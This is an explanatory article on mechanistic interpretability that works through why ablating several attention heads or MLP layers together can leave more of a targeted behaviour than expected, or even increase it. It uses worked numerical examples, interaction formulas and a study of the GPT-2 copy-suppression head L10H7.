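# Why ablating several components of a language model together can increase the behaviour it was meant to remove

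## Components, ablation and the sign of an effect

Ablation is the removal of part of a trained neural network to see what changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use it to find which parts of a language model matter for a task. They can also use it to edit the model. If a handful of parts seem to produce an unwanted behaviour, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes or stating invented facts, then deleting more of those parts ought to remove more of the behaviour.

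That reasoning can fail because deleting several parts together may remove less of the behaviour than expected, or even increase it. This can happen in two main ways. Some of the deleted parts may already have been suppressing the behaviour, or a part that produces the behaviour in the intact model may start to suppress it once other parts are gone. To tell these cases apart, we need to define some terms and keep track of whether each effect is positive or negative.

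### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each position in the text the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which starts out as an encoding of the token at that position. Every layer then adds something to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, write the step as

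z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention heads and m(l) is the output of its MLP, or multi-layer perceptron. This running sum is the residual stream. No layer can overwrite it. A layer can only add, although what it adds may cancel something that an earlier layer put there.

An attention head moves information from one position to another using four matrices, which *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes. The query and key matrices determine how strongly the current position draws on each position in the text so far. The value matrix selects what to take from those positions, and the output matrix turns the result into the vector that the head adds to the stream. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix,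 applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream. "Component" will mean one attention head or one MLP layer, unless the text names something smaller. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, for a total of 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers.

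After the last layer the model rescales the final vector to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits, one raw score per token, and a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too:

logit of token t = (1/σ) × (starting vector + outputs of all components) · u(t)

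Here u(t) is the unembedding vector of token t, the dot is a dot product, and σ is the size of the final vector before rescaling. The formula is linear only while σ stays fixed, and σ depends on every component. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing one component's output barely changes σ, but they caution that zeroing components in the last few layers might change it more, because those layers contribute most of the final vector's size.

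### Scoring a behaviour

To tell whether an ablation removes a behaviour, researchers need a number that measures the behaviour. They usually use a logit difference, which is the logit of a token that displays the behaviour minus the logit of a token that does not. If a user proposes a wrong answer and asks for confirmation, the two tokens might be "Yes" and "No". Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same quantity from every logit, so a logit difference equals a difference in log-probability. A difference of 2 makes the first token about 7.4 times as likely as the second. When no single token captures the behaviour, researchers may instead measure the share of answers that show it, but unlike a logit difference, that share does not split neatly into a sum over components.

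Let Y(S) be the behaviour score, averaged over a set of prompts, when the set S of components is ablated, and let Y(∅) be the unedited model's score. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports measurements of this kind. It ranked attention heads by their sensitivity to the content or to the abstract form of a reasoning problem, then zeroed the top k for every k up to half the heads in the model. At each step it recorded the logit difference between correct and incorrect answers, with randomly chosen heads as a control.

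The effect of a component c is then Y(∅) − Y({c}), the score with nothing ablated minus the score with only c ablated. A component is a driver if its effect is positive, meaning that ablating it alone lowers the score, and a suppressor if its effect is negative, meaning that ablating it alone raises the score. Papers often subtract the other way round. McGrath and colleagues, for instance, take the logit after ablation minus the logit before, so a helpful layer has a negative effect.

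The same component can be a driver on some prompts and a suppressor on others. Lieberum and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, most of the important MLP layers in Chinchilla strongly promote one or two of the answer letters when those are correct, and have little effect on the other letters or even suppress them. If such a layer is a driver on one half of a prompt set and a suppressor on the other half, its average effect will hide this.

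Researchers found components with the "wrong" sign early on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the logit of B when A appears again. Ablating such heads in small models generally damaged in-context learning, which the study measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In one six-layer model, however, ablating a single induction head improved in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues listed as an unexplained curiosity.

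### What to put in a component's place

A component has to output something, so every ablation is really a replacement.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. This is simple but arbitrary, because zero has no special meaning in the model, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out. A head may add much the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may depend on that vector.

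Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other prompt, typically one of the same form with a key detail changed. A single draw is noisy, and McGrath and colleagues took theirs from 15 alternative prompts. Both methods keep the model closer to its normal range of activity than zeroing does, but they remove less. They delete what varies across the reference prompts and preserve what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) states explicitly. Removing a behaviour therefore requires reference prompts that don't elicit it. If the prompts all invited flattery, for example, the component's average output would still push the model towards flattery. Zero, mean and resample ablation can also give different results for the same component.

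A joint ablation sets all the components in S to their replacement values in a single run of the model. Every component outside S still computes its output as usual, but from a changed residual stream, and this causes most of the unexpected effects.

### Direct and total effects

Ablating a component changes the output in two ways. It removes the component's own term from the sum that makes up the logits, and the resulting change is the direct effect. It also changes the input to later components, and the resulting change in what they add to the sum is the indirect effect. The total effect, which includes both, determines whether the component is a driver or a suppressor.

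A component's direct effect can be computed from the vector v that it adds at the final position. If d is the unembedding vector of the behaviour token minus that of the comparison token, then with σ frozen the component contributes v · d / σ to the logit difference. This method is called direct logit attribution. It needs only one run of the model to cover every component, whereas total effects need at least one further run per component. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a score of this type for sets of heads, adding up the members' scores, but states that the sum need not match the effect of ablating the set.

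Even for a single component, the direct effect often doesn't match the total effect. Lieberum and colleagues picked out the 45 components of Chinchilla with the largest direct effects on the correct answer (32 heads and 13 MLP layers, which accounted for 80 per cent of all the positive direct effect) and found that their total effects agreed "only somewhat" with their direct ones. The top two components had much smaller total effects than direct ones, and one head in layer 24 had a large total effect that acted mainly through later heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) tested models on finding one relevant passage in a long text. Some heads contributed strongly to the logit of the right answer while drawing mostly on irrelevant parts of the text, and ablating them hurt performance no more than ablating random heads. In *AtP* (2024), which deals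 with fast gradient-based estimates of total effects, two of the worst underestimates were for nodes whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, because later parts of the model cancelled most of what those nodes contributed directly.

A component's direct and total effects can have opposite signs. Suppose component A adds 1 to the logit difference, a later component B subtracts twice whatever A adds, and the rest of the model contributes 3. With nothing ablated, the score is Y(∅) = 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. Removing A's term while holding B at −2 lowers the score to 1, so A has a direct effect of +1. If B is recomputed after A is removed, it contributes 0 and the score rises to 3, so the total effect of A is 2 − 3 = −1. Someone using direct logit attribution to choose components to delete would include A, but deleting it would make the behaviour stronger.

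McGrath and colleagues give a toy model of this kind in which the later part subtracts exactly what the earlier part added, so the total effect is zero. Doubling the subtraction would give the total effect the opposite sign to the direct one. Lieberum and colleagues mention an opposite sign as a theoretical possibility in a footnote, but report no measured case. In a real model, McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that suppress the top prediction, and suppress it less when an attention layer that promotes it is ablated. Together with other attention layers that compensated, these restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit at middle depths, so on average the total effect kept the sign of the direct one. But those ablations covered whole attention or MLP layers, and the results were averaged over layers and prompts, so individual heads could still behave differently.

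Direct logit attribution is safest for choosing which components to ablate when they are close to the output, because few later components remain to react. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that the method becomes less accurate with distance from the unembedding.

### Making an ablation permanent

The ablations above last for one run of the model. An engineer can make one permanent by changing the weights. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) writes an attention layer as the incoming stream plus one term per head, where each term ends in multiplication by that head's output matrix. Most code stores these matrices side by side in one large output projection. Setting a head's slice of that projection to zero removes its term on every prompt and at every position, which reproduces zero ablation exactly. An experiment that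 ablates the head only at the final position therefore tests a milder change than this edit makes. To make mean ablation permanent, the engineer sets the slice to zero and adds the head's average output to the layer's constant bias. Resample ablation has no permanent version because its replacement vector changes from run to run.

A gentler edit projects a single direction out of a weight matrix. If r is a vector of length 1 and W is the matrix that produces a component's output, the edit replaces W with W − r(rᵀW), and the output v becomes v − (r · v)r. The component no longer adds anything along r, but the rest of its output is unchanged. In two dimensions, with v = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the edited output is (0, 4), which has four fifths of the original length. If r lies along d, the edit removes the component's direct effect on the logit difference, but later components still receive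 the rest of its output. Results from zero ablation therefore may not apply to this kind of edit.

### Three outcomes of a joint ablation

Take an unedited score of 2.0 and two drivers, A and B. Ablating A alone brings the score to 1.2, and ablating B alone brings it to 1.4, so their effects are 0.8 and 0.6. If the effects simply added up, ablating both would leave 0.6. Three other results need to be kept apart:

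| Score with A and B ablated | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | The joint ablation removes less than expected |
| 1.5 | Non-monotone ablation: more of the behaviour remains than after ablating A alone |
| 2.3 | Backfire: the score is above its unedited level |

Readers can easily mistake evidence for one row for evidence for another. Most of the literature concerns shortfalls, often for a single head, where the expected effect of ablation is the head's direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose ablation lowers the score by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. This is self-repair, but the ablation still lowered the score, so a finding that a model repairs most of the damage is not a finding of backfire. Backfire is always non-monotone, because the empty set is a subset of every other set,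 but a non-monotone result such as 1.5 can still be better than no ablation.

In the row with 1.5, B's effect has changed sign. Removing B from the intact model lowered the score by 0.6, but removing it after A raises the score from 1.2 to 1.5. This change is called sign inversion. The score could also reach 1.5 without inversion. If B had been a suppressor from the start, with an effect of −0.3, plain addition would give 2.0 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.5. Having such a component in the chosen set is called suppressor contamination. Ablating B alone distinguishes the two cases, because this raises the score if B is a suppressor but not if B is a driver whose effect inverts.

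Both phrases are descriptive labels rather than established terms. Papers use the terms "negative heads" and "copy suppression" for components that push against an output in the intact model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied a name-completion task in the small model GPT-2, introduced "Negative Name Mover Heads" for heads that lower the logit of the names they attend to. "Counterweights" is a newer name, from *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. The usual terms for changes that follow an ablation are self-repair, the Hydra effect, backup heads and anti-erasure. "Interaction" is the general term for cases where the joint effect of several ablations differs from the sum of their separate effects.

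## What the arithmetic of joint ablation predicts

### When effects add

If components do not interact, the effect of ablating several of them is the sum of their separate effects. For a set C,

Y(C) = Y(∅) − sum of effect(c) over every component c in C

Deleting a driver then always lowers the behaviour score, and deleting a suppressor always raises it, regardless of which other components are deleted. Ablating all of C raises the score if its suppressors have a larger combined effect than its drivers.

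This happens easily when someone ranks components by the size of their effects and ignores the sign. For example, a model might have a behaviour score of 2.0 and five components with effects of +0.6, +0.5, +0.3, −0.4 and −0.9. The table gives the score after each deletion, both when the components are deleted in signed order and when they are deleted in order of size.

| Components deleted | Signed order | Order of size |
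|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

If the engineer deletes components in order of their signed effects, they can stop after three, when only suppressors are left. Deleting them in order of absolute effect size makes the score rise above its unedited level, fall below it, and then rise above it again, even though the components in this model don't interact.

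Ranking components by the size of their effect, whatever its sign, makes sense when the aim is to explain a model, because a suppressor is as much part of the mechanism as a driver. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied the name-completion task in GPT-2 small by restoring one head at a time in a run on an altered prompt. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean in either direction. Using logit difference as the score, they detected both Negative Name Mover Heads, which suppress the right name, but only one of the three heads that copy it to the output. The resulting list helps describe the circuit, but it would be a poor guide to which heads to delete.

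In practice, ranking components by signed effect works better than ranking them by the size of the effect alone. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition. They ablated the top-ranked head, then the top two, and so on up to about 25, and recorded the loss in task score as a share of the loss from ablating every head. Averaged with more weight on small sets, the share was 0.64 when they ranked heads by signed effect and 0.56 when they ranked the same effects by size. With edge attribution patching, a fast gradient-based estimate, the figures were 0.56 and 0.39. In the worst of the fifteen combinations of model and task, ranking by the size of this estimate gave −0.07, meaning that the ablations on balance raised the task score.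 Poor estimates can lead to this result even when the signs are kept. A refined version of edge attribution patching, ranked by signed effect, scored −0.03 at its worst.

Cancellation between a model's components can be very large. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) counted the components needed to account for 90 per cent of what reaches the output for a prediction. The count was in the tens with the signs of the contributions kept and in the tens of thousands with the signs dropped, because most of the small contributions cancel. These counts measure contributions to the output, not the effects of ablation, but they suggest that components pushing against a behaviour are common.

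### Measures that discard the sign

Some popular measures never had a sign to begin with. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's output probabilities before ablation, P, with those after it, Q:

KL = sum over all tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t))

The KL divergence between the original and ablated models' output distributions is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and one of them displays the behaviour. Ablating a driver lowers that token's probability to 0.3, while ablating a suppressor raises it to 0.7. Both ablations have a KL divergence of 0.087, so ranking components by KL places the two equally. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that logit difference, by contrast, can change in either direction. The paper treats this as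 a drawback of logit difference, which is reasonable for its purpose of finding a small circuit that reproduces the whole model's output.

Rounding alone can make a KL score negative, so a negative score in published results doesn't reveal a suppressor either. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) recomputed the scores that a circuit-discovery library assigns to edges, the connections between components. At the default numerical precision, between 19 and 59 per cent of the scores in three GPT-2 settings were negative or off by more than a tenth, and thousands were negative purely because of rounding.

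KL scores also don't add, even when the underlying effects do. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change in the logits. In the two-token model, a component that lowers the logit difference by 0.2 has a KL score of 0.005. Two such components together lower it by 0.4 and score 0.020, twice the sum of their separate scores, although they don't interact. If one lowers the logit difference by 0.2 and the other raises it by 0.2, their joint score is zero.

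This makes results such as those of *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) harder to interpret. The paper scored heads involved in sycophancy by the KL divergence after zeroing them. The joint effect of the top six heads was 0.17 to 0.24 of the sum of their separate effects, which the paper attributes to the heads compensating for one another. Heads that push in opposite directions would also give a low ratio. For the top ten heads, the ratio was 0.96 for one form of sycophancy and between 1.27 and 1.48 for two others, but a ratio of KL scores can exceed 1 even when the heads don't interact. The logit difference is a better measure for testing whether effects add.

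### The terms that plain addition leaves out

When components do interact, addition needs extra terms. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove an exact formula for the joint effect of any set C:

Y(∅) − Y(C) = sum of effect(c) over every component c in C + sum of I(T) over every subset T of C with two or more members

Here I(T) is the interaction of the components in T. For a pair it is

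I(A,B) = Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y({A,B}) − Y(∅)

which is the joint effect of A and B minus the sum of their separate effects. For three components, I(A,B,C) is whatever part of their joint effect remains after subtracting the three single effects and the three pairwise interactions. The general definition is

I(T) = − sum over every subset R of T of (−1)^(|T|−|R|) × Y(R)

where |T| is the number of components in T. To prove the formula, one puts this definition into the sum and collects the terms. The score of every partial set then appears equally often with a plus and with a minus, so only Y(∅) and Y(C) survive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues state the result for resample ablation, but the algebra uses nothing except the table of scores, so it holds for zero and mean ablation too.

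A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 interactions, which is 4 for three components, 1,013 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Most of these could be negligible, but the formula gives no reason to expect that.

### When an effect changes sign

The formula gives a simple condition for sign inversion. Ablating A and B together has the same result as ablating B first and then A, so

joint effect = effect(B) + effect(A after B)

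The joint effect also equals effect(A) + effect(B) + I(A,B). Setting the two expressions equal and cancelling effect(B) leaves

effect(A after B) = effect(A) + I(A,B)

Once B is ablated, A's effect therefore inverts if the interaction has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. The same I(A,B) is added to B's effect once A is ablated, so the component with the smaller effect inverts more easily.

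In the earlier example of two drivers with effects of 0.8 and 0.6, a joint score of 1.0 corresponds to an interaction of −0.4, and both remain drivers. If the interaction is below −0.6, the weaker driver inverts and the ablation becomes non-monotone. The joint ablation backfires only if the interaction is below −1.4, which is minus the sum of the two effects. Two drivers can therefore produce a backfire with no suppressor in the chosen set, but only if their interaction is strongly negative.

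In the usual textbook patterns, ablating one component can make another's effect appear or vanish, but it does not change the effect's sign. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes components that act like logic gates. In an AND gate, the model needs both A and B, so the score is 1 with both intact and 0 otherwise. Each has an effect of 1, the joint effect is also 1, and the interaction is −1. Once B is ablated, A's effect is zero. In an OR gate, either component is enough, so both separate effects are 0, the joint effect is 1, and the interaction is +1.

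In an inversion, a component's effect changes sign once another component is removed. Suppose head B marks an earlier word and head A copies the marked word to the output. Using invented numbers, let the score be 1 plus A's contribution, which is 2 if A copies the marked word and −1 if the mark is missing and A copies some other word. The score is 3 for the intact model, 1 without A, 0 without B and 1 without both. A and B are drivers with effects of 2 and 3, their interaction is −3, and A's effect after B is removed is 2 − 3 = −1. An engineer who has deleted B to lower the score would therefore raise it from 0 to 1 by deleting A as well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured inversions in both directions in GPT-2 small.

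With larger sets, all the interactions that link a component to the deleted set count. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that

effect(A after C) = effect(A) + sum of I(R with A added) over every non-empty subset R of C

Measuring the left-hand side takes two scores, one with C ablated and one with both C and A ablated. This gives the total of all those interactions without working out each one separately. The score has to keep its sign. Gong and colleagues, who were looking for backup components, compared the squared size of each component's effect before and after the deletion, so a component whose effect went from +0.5 to −0.5 would show no change.

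### Two ways to measure one component

Interactions can occur between ablated components, but also between a single component and the rest of the model's activity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define this second kind using ideas from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that traces an effect through intermediate variables.

Take a prompt a on which the model shows the behaviour and a matched prompt a′ on which it does not. Let M(a) be the output of component M on prompt a, and let Y(a, M(a′)) be the score when the model runs on a with M's output taken from a′. Then

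NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the drop in the score when M alone takes its value from a′, which is M's effect under resample ablation. "Indirect" refers to the route from the prompt through M to the output, so the NIE is a total effect in the terms used so far. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the rise in the score when M alone takes its value from a. The two would be equal if the rest of the model's activity did not affect what M does. The mediated interaction (INT) is the difference between them. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, a medical statistics paper, has the same four-term expression.

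*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an example in which the whole effect comes from interaction. A drug activates a protein in the body, and the two then act on the disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein has any effect without the other. PIE is therefore zero, but blocking the protein in a treated patient removes the whole benefit, so NIE equals INT. Interactions can also reverse an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study of stomach infections in which drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones.

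INT can also hide a component's effect. One head in GPT-2 small had a PIE of 2.58 but an NIE of only 0.29, because its INT was −2.28, so ablation alone made the head look minor. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, observe that statisticians often regard mediated interaction as a nuisance, but argue that it can carry useful information about how a cause works.

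### What limits the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a bound on INT. Three things determine it. One is how far M's output moves between the two prompts, a vector δ_M. Another is how far the rest of the residual stream moves at the point where M writes to it, δ_B. The last is the curvature of the function Ψ that turns the stream at that point into the final score. In symbols,

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

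|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ over the region)

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram that the two movements span, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. With one dimension and Ψ(z) = z², suppose the stream is at 0 on prompt a′, M moves it by 1 and everything else moves it by 2. The four scores are 9, 1, 4 and 0, so INT = 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. The second derivative of z² is 2, and 1 × 2 × 2 is also 4. If both movements were half as large, INT would fall to 1.

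INT is zero if changing the prompt leaves either M or the rest of the stream unchanged. It is also zero if M and the rest contribute additively to the score, as they do when Ψ is affine (a linear function plus a constant) over the region.

How well NIE and PIE agree therefore depends heavily on the choice of prompts. On subject-verb agreement, where a and a′ differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, NIE and PIE ranked heads in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On name completion with all the names replaced, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A researcher who tests only near-identical prompts could conclude that interactions are unimportant, then find that they matter on more varied prompts.

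Test models can mislead in the same way. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on transformers built with Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights, because the right answer is then known. Tracr gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled programs and found that in 99 of them the magnitude of INT stayed below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. A method can therefore do well on these models while rarely having to deal with INT.

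But even if INT is zero everywhere, the effects of separate ablations need not add up to the effect of a joint ablation. Suppose A writes 1, B copies A's output, and the score is B's output. Everything is linear, so INT is zero for both. Ablating A, B, or both lowers the score by 1. The interaction between them is −1 because A affects the score only through B. The curvature bound applies to a component and the rest of the stream, so it doesn't cover this case.

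### A worked example with three components

The same thing happens in a small model, with illustrative numbers, that has two drivers and a suppressor. Driver A writes 3 and driver B writes 2. The suppressor S comes later and writes 0.5 − 0.8x, where x is the total driver output left after any ablation. The behaviour score Y is the sum of the three components' outputs, and every ablation sets a component's output to zero.

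In the intact model, the drivers write 5 in total and S writes 0.5 − 4 = −3.5, so Y is 1.5. Without A, the drivers write only B's 2 and S writes 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1, so Y is 0.9. The table gives every case.

| Ablated | Score | Score if effects added |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| S | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and S | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| B and S | 3.0 | 4.6 |
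| A, B and S | 0 | 4.0 |

The separate effects are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and −3.5 for S. Ranking by absolute effect puts S first and A second, but deleting these two backfires, raising the score from 1.5 to 2.0. Ranking by signed effect puts A and B first, and deleting them lowers the score to 0.5.

The gap between the last two columns is the total interaction, which gives I(A,S) = 2.4, I(B,S) = 1.6 and I(A,B) = 0. The interaction of all three is also zero, because the pairs account for the whole gap of 4.0 in the last row. The backfire comes from including a suppressor in the deleted set. Both non-zero interactions are positive, so they make the backfire smaller than addition predicts. Without their interaction, deleting A and S would have left 4.4.

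The effect of S changes sign as the drivers are removed. It is −3.5 in the intact model, −3.5 + 2.4 = −1.1 once A is gone, and −3.5 + 2.4 + 1.6 = +0.5 once both drivers are gone. With nothing left to cancel, S only contributes its constant 0.5 to the behaviour. An engineer should therefore delete S only if both drivers have also been removed, in which case the score falls to zero. S is a suppressor as long as the surviving drivers write more than 0.625 in total. Someone who measured it on prompts where A and B write nothing would classify it as a driver.

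Components can interact even though every step in this model is linear, because ablating one can change the effect of another. A's direct effect is 3, but in the intact model S cancels 2.4 of it, so ablating S raises A's effect from 0.6 to 3. In a linear model, the interaction between two components equals minus the indirect effect that the earlier one has through the later one. The interaction is therefore positive when the later component cancels the earlier one's effect and negative when it passes the signal on, as in the copying example.

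### What only measurement can settle

Real models are not linear, so that rule gives at most a first guess for them. The decomposition can't predict anything because it is an identity and fits any table of scores, including one in which every pair of drivers backfires. The curvature bound limits the size of INT but not its sign. Computing the bound would require finding the largest curvature of a deep network over a whole region, whereas measuring INT on a pair of prompts takes four runs.

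The INT of each component doesn't determine how two of them interact. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found heads that all had positive INT but whose interactions with the same third group had opposite signs. More generally, Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed from a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a backup from a component that never matters. The two can match exactly on all three quantities if the backup writes nothing while the main component is working, but ablating the main component makes only the backup important. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) also measures the interaction between a head and an MLP by ablating both, in this case by deleting them in the weights, but it reports only the interaction's absolute value, not its sign.

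Measuring Y(C) for one chosen set takes a single run per prompt, but searching for a good set takes far more computation. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and therefore 10,296 pairs, even before counting triples. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that exact control for interactions would require a full search over combinations, which is infeasible for current models. Sampling sets takes less computation. *Slaying the Hydra* trained a ranking on sampled sets of heads, and it removed 0.65 of the task score on the weighted average described above, or 0.67 with settings tuned for each task. Ranking heads one at a time by signed effect had already reached 0.64, and ignoring the signs had lowered that figure by 0.08. On those tasks, keeping track of signs mattered more than accounting for interactions. But these are averages over ordinary skills. The components behind a particular unwanted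 behaviour may interact much more strongly, in either direction, and an engineer can find out only by ablating them together.

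## How a suppressor head works: evidence from dissecting single heads

In the three-component example, the suppressor was assumed to write less against the behaviour when the drivers wrote less in favour of it. A well-studied head in GPT-2 small works in much the same way. This head, L10H7, is head 7 in layer 10 (both counted from zero), the second-to-last of twelve layers. It is one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the correct name in the name-completion task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the head does on ordinary text.

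### Copy suppression step by step

Given the words "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again, when the right continuation is "war". L10H7 corrects this kind of mistake, which takes three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers write a prediction into the residual stream for a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. L10H7 reads that prediction and attends to the token's earlier occurrence.
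3. L10H7 writes a vector that lowers the token's logit.

To test how often the head follows this pattern, McDougall and colleagues ran the model on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. They mean-ablated the head and selected the 5 per cent of predictions that worsened most, which accounted for half of the head's total benefit. In 80 per cent of a sample of these predictions, they found all three steps: a token from the text was among the ten strongest predictions at the head's input, it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and its logit was among the ten the head lowered most. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head suppressed a third "Adobe" in favour of "passwords".

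On ordinary text, L10H7 improves the model on average. It looks like a defect on the name-completion task only because the right answer there is a word already in the text.

### Tests on the weights

A head's query and key matrices form its QK circuit, which determines where it attends. Its value and output matrices form its OV circuit, which determines what it writes. Both circuits are products of fixed weight matrices, so McDougall and colleagues could test them on every token in the vocabulary without running the model on any text.

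If the head attends to a single position, and that position holds information about only one token, the OV circuit's weights give the change in the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Under these idealised conditions, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most for 84.70 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary. On real text, in cases where the head gave a token more than 10 per cent of its attention, the figure was 78.24 per cent. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The head also lowers the logits of words closely related to the one it attends to, such as "prison" when it attends to "prisons".

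For the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues gave the query side the unembedding vector of one token, as if the model were predicting only that token, and computed how strongly the head would attend to each token in the vocabulary. For 95.72 per cent of tokens, the strongest match was the predicted token itself. The match was much weaker when they replaced the prediction on the query side with the token's input encoding. This suggests that the head responds to predictions and is not just matching identical tokens, which was possible because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to score them.

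The last test was an ablation that removes everything from L10H7 except copy suppression. At each position it keeps the head's output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly. From each of these it keeps only the part that points against the token's own unembedding vector. The result is a ratio of two KL divergences from the unedited model:

effect kept = 1 − (KL after the restricted ablation / KL after mean-ablating the head's direct effect)

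This came to 76.9 per cent on average over OpenWebText, and 88.1 per cent in the 1 per cent of predictions where mean ablation changed the output most.

This is unusually strong evidence about a single head, but the 76.9 per cent figure is easy to overinterpret. KL divergence has no sign, so the figure is a share of the change in the model's output, not in any behaviour score. The attention filter is also lenient, keeping 95.2 per cent of the effect when applied alone, and the ablation keeps more than half of the effect of many other late heads too. In a stricter version, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention using only the part of the stream that lies along the unembedding vectors. This kept 25 per cent of the effect, or 61 per cent after they included related words and fitted a correction for each token. Copy suppression therefore describes what L10H7 writes better than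 it describes what triggers the head.

### Why the head falls quiet without its drivers

L10H7 attends little to a repeated token, and does little to suppress it, unless something earlier in the model predicts that token. In the name-completion task, the prediction comes mainly from the Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name. McDougall and colleagues took the input that two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, receive from the Name Mover Heads and replaced it with activity from other prompts. Before the change, the negative heads attended much more to the right name than to the wrong one. Afterwards, the difference in attention was only 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. The heads' weights were unchanged, but they no longer received the signal that triggers suppression.

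Ablating such a driver therefore also removes the suppression it was causing. This is a form of self-repair, and the two negative heads account for 39 per cent of the self-repair that follows ablation of the Name Mover Heads. As in the three-component example, ablating the suppressor as well should have little effect if all the drivers are gone, but if some remain, it stops the suppressor from counteracting them.

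L10H7 can't counteract every driver. It reads the residual stream before layer 10's attention heads write to it, so it can't respond to copying by other heads in its own layer or by any later component.

The amount of suppression that remains may also depend on how the Name Mover Heads are edited. McDougall and colleagues split these heads' output into a part along the right name's unembedding vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributed slightly more to L10H7's preference for that name. Zeroing the heads removes both parts, but projecting only the name's direction out of their output leaves the perpendicular part, so some of the suppression might continue.

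The Name Mover Heads and L10H7 attend to the same name, and only by examining their OV circuits can an engineer see that the Name Mover Heads raise its logit and L10H7 lowers it. Attention patterns are therefore not enough to decide which heads to leave out of an ablation. Anyone who selects heads because they attend to the words involved in a behaviour will probably select both drivers and suppressors.

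### One head, opposite signs on different prompts

L10H7 lowers the model's loss on average, but McDougall and colleagues found that it worsened almost as many predictions as it improved. Whether it counts as a driver or a suppressor depends on the repeated word.

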